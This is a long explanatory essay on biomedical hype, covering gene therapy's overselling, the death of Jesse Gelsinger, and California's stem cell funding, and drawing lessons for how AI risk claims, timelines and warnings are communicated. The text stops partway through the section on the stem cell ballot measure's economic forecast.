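# What biomedical hype teaches about communicating AI risk

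## What is hype, and can a warning be hype?

Hype is a public claim about a technology's effects, good or bad, that is stronger than the evidence available at the time. Scholars of science communication have documented it most thoroughly in biomedicine. Over several decades, scientists and their backers told the public that gene therapy (treating disease by changing a patient's genes), stem cells (cells that can grow into other kinds of tissue) and personalised medicine (choosing treatments by a patient's genetic make-up) would soon transform health care. Much of this came late or has not come. Researchers, companies and campaigners now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Some say it will cure diseases, some say it will match human ability by a certain year, and some say it may escape human control. Lawmakers have to act on such claims before anyone knows which are right,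 so they need a way to tell an exaggerated claim from one that is merely bold.

### Telling hype from a bold claim

People mostly call something hype in hindsight. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2014), in *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures*, noticed that brain research projects are accused of hype when they miss their goals, and that often only the framing separates an expectation from hype. Hindsight can't help a listener who has to decide today, and it also gets some cases wrong, because a claim that went beyond its evidence can come true and a careful forecast can fail. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defined AI hype as any claim about a system's abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. One of her examples was the belief that language models, the systems behind chatbots,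 can reason in a general way. That example has aged badly, since models now solve research problems in mathematics. Even so, someone who announced general reasoning in 2022 based on a few test scores may well have gone beyond the evidence available then.

In a 2013 paper on hype and public trust, the ethicists Zubin Master and David Resnik proposed a scale instead of a dividing line. Publicity that keeps to established facts is at one end and unsupported prediction is at the other. The scale covers predictions of harm as well as benefit. Most claims worth making fall somewhere in between, because generalising from an experiment already goes a little beyond the evidence.

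Placing a claim on the scale requires two judgements, which the philosopher Intemann (2020) identifies in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*. The first is how the audience will interpret the claim. Reviewers of a grant proposal expect enthusiasm and know enough to discount it, but most patients and policymakers do not. The second is how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

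Her main example is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about a Stanford trial of stem cells in stroke patients. The headline described the researchers as "stunned". The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and the researchers designed it to test safety, not benefit. Six of the patients suffered serious adverse effects. The lead author warned against "overselling" the results but also told the newspaper that a 71-year-old who had used a wheelchair was walking again. It is debatable whether anyone said anything false, but readers could easily have come away thinking that the evidence for the treatment was much better than it was.

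Omission can have the same effect. *Spinning the Genome* (Caulfield, 2018) describes a study in which Caulfield, a health-law scholar, and two colleagues read 307 news articles on platelet-rich plasma, an injection popular with athletes. Of the sports stories, 82.8% presented the treatment as routine and 5.2% as experimental, although there was little evidence that it worked for most sports injuries. Caulfield and his colleagues call this implicit hype.

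Several studies count how often the press mentions a technology's benefits and risks, but these counts can't settle whether the coverage is hype either. One study of North American coverage of the gene-editing tool CRISPR found that 61.4% of articles discussed risks or concerns, and suggested that this portrayal might help policymakers respond in a balanced way. Intemann objected that many of the articles focused on "designer babies", a speculative worry, when errors in the editing itself were a more pressing one.

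### Exaggerated harm

A warning can be hype if the word covers harms, though not everyone uses it that way. Intemann keeps "hype" for exaggerated benefits and calls the pessimistic kind alarmism, because the speaker wants to produce enthusiasm in one case and caution or fear in the other. The sociologist Peter Weingart uses one word for both. His example is a 1995 news story, based on an American Heart Association press release, which reported that 60 million Americans on a type of blood-pressure drug might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The story left out that the danger applied mainly to people who already had heart disease, and that the studies had looked only at short-acting versions of the drugs at higher than normal doses.

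The disagreement is largely about a label, since Intemann asks the same two questions about both kinds of exaggeration. But her second question is about the consequences of being wrong, and these can justify a warning on weaker evidence than a promise would need. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that the eggs of mice in her control group were deteriorating. She traced the damage to BPA, a chemical that had leached out of the animals' plastic cages and bottles after someone washed them with the wrong detergent. At the time, manufacturers used BPA in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public and regulators based on limited evidence from mice, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning was defensible because limited evidence may be enough when the possible harm is severe and falls on infants.

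Her argument supports speaking early, but not sounding certain. "This chemical damages the eggs of mice and might harm babies, so keep it out of bottles until we know more" is a warning based on thin evidence, but it is not hype. Claiming on the same evidence that "this chemical is making children infertile" would have been hype.

### Who gains from exaggeration

Caulfield traces hype back to the 1980s, when researchers were lobbying for the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA. The people he asks nearly always blame the media instead. To persuade politicians to fund the project, the researchers held out the prospect of cures in the near future. Once governments had paid on those terms, scientists competing for grants had to make similar promises. In a 2017 study, senior researchers spoke anonymously about the part of a grant application where they predict the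 work's benefits to society. Many admitted that what they had written there amounted to "charades" and "made-up stories".

Career incentives also encourage hype. Trinh and Turner (2025), in *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*, point out that universities weigh grant income and papers in prestigious journals when deciding whom to keep, and that some medical researchers must raise part or all of their own salaries. Journals favor work that looks new and exciting. According to one count that Caulfield cites, the frequency of positive words in scientific abstracts rose from 2% to 17.5% between 1974 and 2014.

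Universities then publicise the results, because press attention helps them win government support and private donations. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research with the papers behind them. They found that 40% exaggerated health advice, 33% exaggerated claims about causes, and 36% exaggerated inferences from animal studies, and that the exaggerations carried over into the news. Comparing texts cannot prove that a release misled a given journalist, but it does show that much of the overstatement was already in the press releases. The press adds more, because it depends on stories that people want to read. In a study of genetics coverage that Caulfield co-wrote, headlines were twice as likely as the stories under them to exaggerate the science to a moderate or high degree.

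Companies gain customers and investors from hype. Thais sees this as a particular problem in AI, where private money dominates research. That money came to about $93.5 billion in 2022, eighteen times the 2013 figure. Investors want quick returns, so developers seeking their money have reason to play up speed and novelty and play down doubts about safety.

Few of these people think they are lying. Senior British press officers, interviewed about brain-scan stories that looked overblown to outside researchers, thought both the press releases and the resulting articles were balanced. Caulfield concludes that everyone involved benefits in the short term, so hardly anyone has a reason to tone the message down. This account can apply to bad news too. People who study dangers also compete for grants and headlines, and Caulfield has accused ethicists of exaggerating the perils of new technologies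 as well as their promise.

### The hype cycle and the sociology of expectations

The best-known model of how hype unfolds is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, which plots expectations of a technology against time. A breakthrough attracts interest, and expectations climb to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations" while proof is still scarce. Early users report problems, and expectations sink into a "Trough of Disillusionment". They recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and settle on a "Plateau of Productivity". *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presents the curve as a way to separate hype from reality and decide when to adopt a technology. But the curve describes real technologies poorly. In 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column traced technologies through Gartner's own charts and found that perhaps a fifth followed the whole course.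 Many came into wide use without the peak and trough, and others boomed and went bust. The data are also subjective, because Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits; Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania called them "vibe-based". *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) searches for evidence that the cycle exists, and later scholars cite it when they criticise the model as inaccurate and too simple. *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (BigDATAwire, 2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner had generative AI (systems that produce text and images) sliding towards the trough, but use and investment kept growing. A defender can reply that the curve tracks expectations and not use, but it would have misled a company that read it as advice to wait.

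Sociologists of expectations argue that a promise gives people reasons to act before anyone can check it. An official can cite it to justify a budget. Researchers from several fields adopt it as a common goal, investors arrive, and the money pays for prototypes that make the promise look more plausible. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine write of the "performative force" of expectations, meaning that expectations help bring about the future they describe. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen give the example of President Kennedy, who asked Congress in 1961 to pay for a Moon landing. He knew that the technology did not exist, and the money he obtained helped create it.

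Belief and money do not always make a prediction come true. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen also describe the attempt to detect lies with brain scanners. More than a decade after the first published results, and after several patent applications, a working detector still looked far off. A warning can make its own prediction false, because people who believe it may prevent the harm.

Vague promises tend to last longest. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) draws on van Lente and colleagues to argue that a technology with broad, loosely defined uses can survive disappointment because its backers can turn to another use. He coins the term "deep hype" for promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Their proponents set them so far in the future, and define them so loosely, that hardly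 anyone can check them now. This criticism is fair when a promise has no date or test, but it has much less force against a forecaster who gives both.

### Criti-hype

Critics of a technology can spread hype, just as its sellers can. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that both depends on the hype it attacks and adds to that hype. Such a critic accepts the sellers' boasts about what the technology can do, but calls the results terrible instead of wonderful.

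*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives a clear case of a warning that is hype. In 2021, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software, which its makers say can read feelings from faces, to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Scientific evidence shows that people do not express emotions uniformly, so the software cannot do what he feared. A law based on his worry might stop the police from using it at protests but let employers keep judging job applicants with a tool that does not work. Its sellers could also cite the senator as someone who believed it works.

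Some critics also call warnings about advanced AI hype. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by industry leaders and researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different complaint. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was close hoped to slow its development but sped it up.

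A warning is criti-hype only if the boast it repeats is false. The boasts about emotion recognition are false, but this is less true of those about language models, where several abilities that critics dismissed as sales talk have since appeared. A signatory's financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people without one, but it cannot show that the danger is imaginary. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* goes further and calls dismissing AI as hype, and talk of doom as advertising, "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

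### Safety claims, timelines and warnings

People who speak to policymakers about AI risk make three kinds of statement, which can go wrong in different ways.

A safety claim states that an AI system is or is not safe enough for a particular use. One example is "This chatbot is safe for a bank to use to answer customers' questions." Such a claim resembles a drug maker's claim about a medicine. Testers can check it before release, but only in the situations they think of. If it is exaggerated, the customers bear the risk.

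A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as "There is a 10% chance by 2030, and an even chance by 2040, that AI will be able to do any job a person does at a computer." Spreading the probability over years is more honest than giving a single date, but harder to score. If 2030 passes without such an AI, the forecast may still have been right. The fair test is calibration, which needs many forecasts. Events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

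A warning is a claim that a harm may happen unless someone acts: "Unless hospitals keep a manual backup, a fault in an AI scheduling system could close their emergency departments." If the hospitals keep a backup and their emergency departments stay open, it is hard to tell whether the danger was real.

Speakers often include a timeline in a warning. For example, someone might tell a committee that AI will outdo the best human hackers within two years, so power companies must prepare. If AI hasn't done so by then, the committee may dismiss the warning, even though the danger has only been delayed.

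### Credibility, trust and support

Credibility, trust in science and support are also distinct. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen list lost trust, damaged reputations and difficulty raising money together as possible consequences of unmet expectations, but these are different things. Credibility is how far an audience believes a particular speaker on a particular subject. Trust in science is a broader attitude to scientists and their institutions. Support is willingness to pay for a technology, permit it or use it.

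Trust in a speaker, trust in scientists generally, and support for a technology can change separately. A voter might stop believing a scientist who promised a gene therapy within five years, but still trust scientists in general and vote for more gene therapy research. Another might believe everything an AI researcher says about a danger and want the technology banned. Someone giving a warning may even want support for the technology to fall, which would be a failure for someone promising benefits.

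Researchers also measure trust, support and credibility differently. Survey questions about confidence in scientists measure trust, while budgets and votes show support. To measure credibility, a researcher has to ask people about one speaker, ideally both before and after a claim fails. Intemann's argument, by contrast, is about the trust an audience ought to have. In her view, hype gives people good reason to distrust a speaker even if nobody believes it. Whether people actually lose trust is an empirical question, and in 2013 Master and Resnik found very little evidence on it.

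## What did overselling do to gene therapy?

A gene therapy puts genetic material into a patient's cells, for example to supply a working copy of a faulty gene. Researchers usually deliver the new gene in a vector, typically a virus altered so that it can't multiply. A doctor can infuse the vector into the patient, or remove some of the patient's cells, add the gene in a laboratory and put the cells back.

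The first patients received altered cells in 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One of them was Ashanthi DeSilva, a young girl with an inherited immune deficiency. The treatment helped give her a functioning immune system, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019). *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* recounts that experts around that time expected gene therapy to treat diseases caused by a single faulty gene in less than a decade. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012.

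### The 1995 review

Five years after those first treatments, the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel of scientists whether the agency was spending its gene therapy money well. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, Orkin and Motulsky (1995) counted 106 protocols (study plans) that the NIH's advisory committee had approved, and 597 people who had received new genes. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and industry was probably spending more. Yet no protocol had definitively shown that gene therapy helped patients.

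Vectors delivered the gene to very few cells, and many researchers used no comparison group and no precise measure of success. Nobody had permanently corrected a genetic disease by adding genes to body cells, even in a mouse. The panel thought only a minority of the human studies could produce useful information.

The panel blamed overselling for hiding this from the public. Researchers and their sponsors in universities, government and industry had led people to think gene therapy was further along than it was. The panel thought this threatened confidence in the field's integrity and might slow its progress. It worried even more about patients. People with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, might neglect their ordinary treatment while they waited for a cure. Couples at risk of having a severely ill child might count on a therapy that did not exist.

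The panel still advised the NIH to keep spending about the same amount on gene therapy. Its members agreed unanimously that the field had extraordinary long-term potential, and they pointed out that bone marrow transplants had often failed for more than two decades before they became accepted. They also advised the NIH to make gene therapy compete with other research for grants and to support more basic science. They asked researchers to be "more restrained" in public.

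Some people in industry disliked the tone of the NIH panel's report, which warned that companies were using premature trials and uncritical reports of results to attract investors. In *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, Brown quoted Alan Smith, head of research at the biotechnology company Genzyme, who agreed that it "doesn't help to be hyping the field" but added that "part of running a business is getting funded". This defence more or less concedes the charge, since a company without results has only its expectations to sell. Brown also spoke to James Wilson, who ran a gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and predicted that academic and commercial programmes would react differently. Wilson was involved in both, having helped to found a gene therapy company called Genovo.

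The panel gave no evidence that confidence was already falling, and researchers kept starting trials. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) counted 66 new trials in 1995 and 113 in 1999.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. Half of the babies born with the severe form die within a month. Gelsinger controlled his milder form with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. In September 1999 he joined a trial at Wilson's institute to find a safe dose of a gene therapy. The researchers did not expect the trial to improve the volunteers' health. Gelsinger told his father that, at worst, he would die and perhaps help doctors save sick babies.

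On 13 September doctors infused an altered adenovirus, a type of cold virus, into the artery supplying his liver. He was the eighteenth volunteer and the second to get the highest dose. Within a day he was confused and jaundiced. His immune system had reacted severely to the virus, and his organs failed one after another. He died on 17 September.

Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes what Gelsinger had and hadn't been told. The consent form warned that the virus could inflame the liver and that this might be life-threatening. It also disclosed, in one sentence, that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in the trial's success, but not how large it was. The researchers did not tell him that earlier volunteers had suffered serious side effects, or that monkeys had died after receiving the virus.

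They had also failed to keep the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, informed. Liver reactions in earlier volunteers were severe enough that the trial's rules required the team to stop and consult the agency, but the team carried on. The researchers changed the protocol several times without telling the FDA. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough to meet the trial's entry requirement. Wilson later said in an interview in Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009) that the protocol hadn't made clear when a volunteer's ammonia level had to be within the limit.

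It is less certain that full disclosure would have led anyone to predict the death. The monkeys that died had received about fifteen times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, and monkeys on his dose had only minor liver trouble. Penn has always maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death. But Gelsinger had a manageable disease and nothing to gain medically, so he might well have withdrawn if he had known about the monkeys and the other volunteers.

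Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, which gave his institute more than $4 million a year. In 1995, Penn's conflict-of-interest committee asked how he could be impartial about research he had a financial stake in. It let him keep the shares, but took away their voting rights and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million, though the price later fell sharply. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision.

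Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the researchers for the first few months. He changed his mind in December 1999, at a public meeting of the NIH's advisory committee, where he learned that "there was never any efficacy in humans". His conversations with Mark Batshaw, one of the lead researchers, had led him to believe that the treatment was working. This is only his side of those conversations, but it is the most direct evidence that overselling played a part in the case. Four years earlier, the panel had warned that families would make unwise decisions because of such beliefs.

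In January 2000 the FDA stopped every trial at the institute, which closed in 2002. The family sued and settled out of court. In 2005 Penn paid the government $517,496 to settle civil charges without admitting them. Wilson accepted restrictions on his human research until 2010 and agreed to write about the lessons of the trial.

### Six hundred and fifty-two missing reports

The inquiry soon spread beyond Penn. Researchers had to report serious adverse events, meaning deaths and grave illnesses among their volunteers, to the NIH as well as the FDA. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) reported that the NIH had not heard about at least six patient deaths, and that one researcher had asked officials to keep a death confidential. After the agencies reminded everyone of the rules, many more reports arrived, bringing the total to 691 by February 2000. Researchers had sent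 only 39 of these to the NIH promptly.

According to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* digest of the newspaper coverage, some of them gave the excuse that they thought the duty had lapsed when the NIH's advisory committee lost its power to approve trials, but the agency stated the requirement in every approval letter. Others admitted that news of deaths could "shake investor confidence in a gene therapy company", even when the new genes had nothing to do with the deaths.

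The 691 events are a poor measure of how dangerous gene therapy was, because many of the volunteers had advanced cancer and would have become gravely ill or died anyway. Later that month, the NIH said it had reviewed hundreds of reports and found nothing linking the deaths in question to the treatment, according to California Healthline. The figure does show that the people responsible for spotting a pattern of harm had been missing nearly all of the reports.

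At a Senate hearing that February, Senator Bill Frist said that federal oversight of gene therapy "is failing", according to BioCentury's *Gene therapy under the gun* (2000). The agencies increased inspections and monitoring, and in 2004 they opened a public database of trials. The advisory committee had lost its power to approve trials in October 1997. An NIH working group's report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), concluded that this had probably weakened oversight, partly because researchers took it to mean that the committee's advice was unimportant. The group recommended that nobody enter a trial until the committee had finished reviewing it.

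### Leukaemia, and the fall in trials

Better news came from France in 2000, when doctors reported that they had successfully treated children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, sometimes called "bubble boy" disease, which leaves a baby almost without an immune system. But by the end of 2002 two of the ten children had developed an illness like leukaemia. The vector, a retrovirus, had inserted itself into their DNA beside a gene that can cause cancer and switched that gene on. Within a few years four of the ten had leukaemia, and one of them died.

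In January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* notes that the agency eased the ban in April, after its advisers discussed how trials for life-threatening diseases could go ahead safely.

Edelstein and colleagues' counts of newly approved trials worldwide show how activity changed around these events.

| Year | New trials | What happened that year |
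|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 66 | NIH panel criticises overselling (December) |
| 1996 | 51 | |
| 1997 | 79 | NIH committee loses its power to approve trials |
| 1998 | 64 | |
| 1999 | 113 | Jesse Gelsinger dies (September) |
| 2000 | 94 | FDA closes Penn's trials; France reports success |
| 2001 | 96 | |
| 2002 | 76 | First leukaemia cases in France |
| 2003 | 53 | FDA halts, then eases, retroviral stem cell trials |

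New trials fell by more than half in four years. Funding figures are harder to find, but reviewers agree that funding fell too. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* attributes a sharp decline in grants for basic research and for making vectors to the whole run of setbacks. According to *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*, investors in small companies lost interest when the promised treatments failed to appear and problems emerged. Large companies dismissed the technology as "always five years away, year after year".

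Even the term "gene therapy" became a liability. "You didn't want that in your grants," Jennifer Doudna, who later helped develop CRISPR gene editing, told Distillations. She said the field had mostly gone away "for at least a decade".

The trial counts suggest a slower and shorter decline than Doudna remembers. The totals for 2000 and 2001 were still higher than for any year before 1999, though researchers must have planned some of those trials before Gelsinger died. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017), which used a later version of the same database, found 117 trials in 1999 and 120 in 2008. Activity was therefore back to its old peak four years before the first European approval. But a count of trials can't show how large or well funded they were, and Doudna was talking mainly about reputation. Research may well have recovered long before the field's reputation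 did.

### Recovery

Part of the recovery came from better vectors. After the Penn trial, Wilson turned from adenoviruses to adeno-associated viruses, which provoke a weaker immune response. His laboratory tested hundreds of them and found that some were best at reaching the heart and others at reaching the liver or the brain.

In 2012 European regulators approved Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Hanna and colleagues think this approval may have been a turning point for investors. New trials reached 163 in 2015, but the evidence for a link is mainly the timing, and investors may have had other reasons. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah for a type of leukaemia, and in 2019 it approved Zolgensma, which uses an adeno-associated virus to treat spinal muscular atrophy, then the most common genetic cause of infant death. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* counted 3,900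 trials in 46 countries from the start of the field to March 2023.

Some gene therapies that worked did not sell. Glybera's maker asked about €1.1 million per patient and found only one paying customer. It let the approval lapse in 2017 because of the cost of manufacturing and further trials, according to *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders*. *Clinical hematopoietic stem cell-based gene therapy* reports that the American company bluebird bio withdrew two approved therapies from Europe after disagreements over payment. By September 2022 its shares had lost more than 94% of their 2018 value, and in 2025 it was being sold to new investors. Pfizer also gave up its haemophilia therapy, Beqvez.

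Patients have also continued to die. In September 2025 a girl under four with a severe brain disorder became the first person to receive CAP-002, a gene therapy from Capsida. She died about 65 hours later. Her dose was about half the highest dose Capsida had tested in monkeys, which had looked healthy months afterwards. When researchers repeated the experiment with a higher dose and examined the monkeys' brains after three days, they found swelling, and one monkey died. These details come from a December 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* report, which 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) summarises. Capsida closed the trial and another that used the same vector but had not yet treated anyone.

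Another death in 2025 has more in common with Gelsinger's. A six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene therapy in China, but the public did not hear about it until *Science* and the website Retraction Watch reported it in 2026, according to Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026). The researchers had already published a paper on the work. 虎嗅网's *基因治疗，与18岁少年之死* (2026) compares the two cases and blames the later one on scientists who broke the rules for academic prestige.

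Regulators have responded much more mildly in 2026 than they did in 2000. In August the FDA stopped a Regenxbio trial for the second time that year, after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). In November Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in people who had taken Zolgensma, though the reports do not establish that the drug caused the tumours. Patient advocates learned of the cases from their doctors, according to *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026). Between these two events the FDA made approval easier for some therapies, with a new framework for treatments that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*).

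The headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* include an FDA approval for Regeneron's hearing-loss therapy and a successful late-stage trial of a CRISPR drug from Intellia, alongside a crisis over Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Supporters now have several successful treatments to weigh against a death, while in 1999 they had almost none. This may be why regulators have stopped individual trials and left the rest of the field alone.

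### Expectations that survived

*Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) found that press coverage of gene therapy didn't show the lower expectations that the hype cycle predicts will follow disappointment. The researchers collected articles published between January 2020 and April 2023 in three British and three American newspapers, and kept 176 after removing duplicates and irrelevant pieces. Two of them read all 176 and compared them with the promises that politicians and scientists made in 2000, when they announced the first draft of the human genome. At that event, President Clinton imagined a future in which "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation.

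The coverage was overwhelmingly positive. Reporters mentioned deaths and failed trials, but usually as obstacles that scientists had since overcome. *The Boston Globe* recalled that a death had "effectively frozen" the field two decades earlier. Other articles praised ultra-precise new tools and "one-and-done" treatments, although doctors did not yet know how long the effects would last. Journalists still expected large profits even as they reported bluebird's troubles. They were most sceptical about price and who would get treatment, but rarely raised either question in articles about safety or profits.

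Hilberg and colleagues conclude that high expectations survived the disappointments. The evidence is good for newspapers but weaker for the public, because finding out what readers believe takes polls. Their sample starts after several therapies had reached patients, so some of the optimism had a basis that it lacked in 1995. The study therefore can't show whether journalists had forgiven the old promises, forgotten them or decided they were finally coming true.

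### How much of the collapse came from overselling?

In 1995, a panel appointed by the NIH's director announced that no gene therapy had worked yet and that researchers were overselling their results. The NIH kept funding the field, and researchers started more trials. The backlash came after a volunteer died and reporters and officials discovered how much the researchers had failed to disclose, which suggests that late cures alone were not enough to bring down the field.

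The different responses to Gelsinger and to the French children suggest that concealment made the backlash worse. Penn's failures came out through an investigation, whereas the French team's cases became public within months. The FDA shut down Penn's programme and tried to disqualify Wilson from research on experimental drugs. After the French cases, it eased its halt on retroviral trials within about three months, although more children had been harmed. But the patients' circumstances also differed. The French children had a disease that could kill them and most had benefited from the treatment, while Gelsinger had a manageable disease and was in a trial that could not help him.

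Harm to patients can also set a field back when nobody hides it. New trials fell from 113 to 96 in the two years after 1999, then to 53 in the next two, around the time of the leukaemia cases. Some of the second fall may be a delayed effect of the Penn scandal, but the cancers gave researchers and regulators a sound scientific reason to slow down.

Wilson thinks gene therapy's fall was coming anyway. He told Scientific American that Gelsinger's death was "a precipitating event" but that "stars were lining up". He has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it spreads the blame. But the 1995 panel had already identified shortcomings in every available vector and noted that cystic fibrosis researchers had underestimated the body's reaction to adenoviruses, the type of virus that killed Gelsinger. More modest researchers would have run into the same biological problems, though perhaps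 with fewer people in their trials.

Overselling probably did most of its damage by helping to cause premature trials and the silence that turned a death into a scandal. The panel complained that enthusiasm for human trials had crowded out basic research, and Wilson later agreed that scientists had not known enough to justify testing on people. "We were drawn into the simplicity of the concept," he said. Overselling also gave people a reason to keep quiet, because a company that has raised money on the prospect of a cure has more to lose when someone dies.

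Investors are a partial exception. They seem to have withdrawn in direct response to missed promises, although accounts of their withdrawal also mention safety problems and don't separate the two causes. They began returning around 2012, at about the time of the first European approval of a gene therapy.

### Wilson's warning to stem cell researchers

In May 2009, as the first human trial of embryonic stem cells approached, Wilson published an essay in *Science* called "A History Lesson for Stem Cells". He urged researchers to avoid gene therapy's "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic". He thought gene therapists had moved too fast because, based on a simple model, the approach "ought to" work. Charities desperate for cures, uncritical reporters, and investors willing to pay before there were results had encouraged them.

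Wilson saw the same pressures building around stem cells, and some new ones. Patients were pressing for treatments, and *Science publishes warning against embryo stem cell hype* (2009) quotes his description of their organisations as "more politically sophisticated than ever". The moral dispute over the use of human embryos gave journalists a "news hook" for even the smallest advance. *Slow down the stem cell hype* (2009) quotes Wilson calling researchers' understanding of the cells "thin with regard to clinical safety and utility". In an interview with *Nature* that week, which BioEdge reproduces in part, he listed three problems that gene therapists would recognise: getting the cells to the right place, immune reactions and tumours.

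Opponents of embryo research were delighted by Wilson's essay. First Things' *Even the Scientists Now Criticize the ESCR Hype* is typical in presenting it as a scientist's confession that supporters had exaggerated. Wilson was complaining about the pace of the research and the promises people were making for it. His essay came too late to influence California voters, who had agreed in 2004 to pay for stem cell research after a campaign full of talk about cures.

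## What did California voters get for their stem cell money?

The people promoting gene therapy mostly had to persuade officials and investors. In 2004, supporters of stem cell research in California instead asked voters, who would be paying, to let the state borrow $3 billion. They told voters to expect cures, lower medical bills and a share of the profits.

### Why a state paid for the research

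Adult bodies contain stem cells that can turn into a few kinds of tissue. Those in bone marrow make blood, and doctors have transplanted marrow since the 1950s. Embryonic stem cells can in theory become any cell in the body, so scientists hoped to grow replacements for tissue lost to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or a spinal injury. In 1998 the biologist James Thomson became the first to obtain human embryonic stem cells, using embryos left over from fertility treatment. Extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo, which the Catholic Church and many other opponents regard as killing a human being.

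In August 2001 President George W. Bush tried to compromise by letting the federal government fund research on embryonic stem cells that scientists had already extracted, but not on any extracted later. His opponents often called this a ban. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* objects that scientists could still use private or state money, and that the NIH spent $294 million on embryonic stem cell research under the policy. But according to PBS's *California Places Stem Cell Research Proposition on Ballot*, the policy left researchers with only about 20 colonies of cells, which many researchers thought were corrupted.

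Robert Klein, a Californian property developer whose teenage son had diabetes, wrote Proposition 71 to get around the limits. The measure made stem cell research a right under the state constitution and set up an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to hand out the $3 billion over about ten years. It gave priority to work that was unlikely to get enough federal money. It also barred the legislature and the governor from diverting the funds, so they could not easily take the money back if the research disappointed people.

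### The campaign and its forecast

Voters were "almost evenly divided" on the measure in a poll that August, according to the Kaiser Daily Women's Health Policy Report's *California Voters Divided in Support of Ballot Measure* (2004), and a later poll had it ahead by 46% to 39%. Supporters then spent $35 million on a campaign that met little organised opposition. Capitol Weekly's *Kudos, criticism mark California stem cell agency as it turns 20* describes the television advertisements. The actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, told viewers that a yes vote "could save the life of someone you love". Christopher Reeve, the Superman actor who was paralysed in a riding accident, had recorded an appeal before he died that autumn. Nobel laureates also appeared.

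The campaign's most striking claim was that about half of California's families could benefit. The California State Controller's Office's *Text of Proposed Laws* describes these as families in which someone has had, or will have, a serious condition that stem cells "could potentially" treat or cure. The conditions included cancer and heart disease, so the figure mainly reflected how common those diseases are and did not measure how likely the treatments were to work. H. Rex Greene, a cancer doctor who opposed the measure, told PBS that supporters were claiming cures for more than 80 diseases without having shown that embryonic cells were safe or effective.

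Supporters also commissioned a financial forecast from Laurence Baker, a health economist at Stanford University, and Bruce Deal, who worked for a consulting firm. Baker and Deal (2004) estimated in *Economic Impact Analysis* that the measure would bring the state between $6.4 billion and $12.6 billion over 35 years, against a cost of $5.4 billion with interest.

They got the lower figure by adding four amounts. CIRM's spending would produce $240 million in taxes. They assumed the measure would make the state's life science industry 2.5% larger, which would produce another $2.2 billion. New treatments would cut the cost of six conditions, including stroke, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, by 1%, saving the state $3.4 billion. Royalties would bring in $537 million. They reasoned that CIRM's research money was about what companies would spend to develop three or four therapies, and assumed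 that these would sell as well as other major biotechnology products and that the state would collect 2% of the revenue. At 4%, royalties would come to $1.1 billion.

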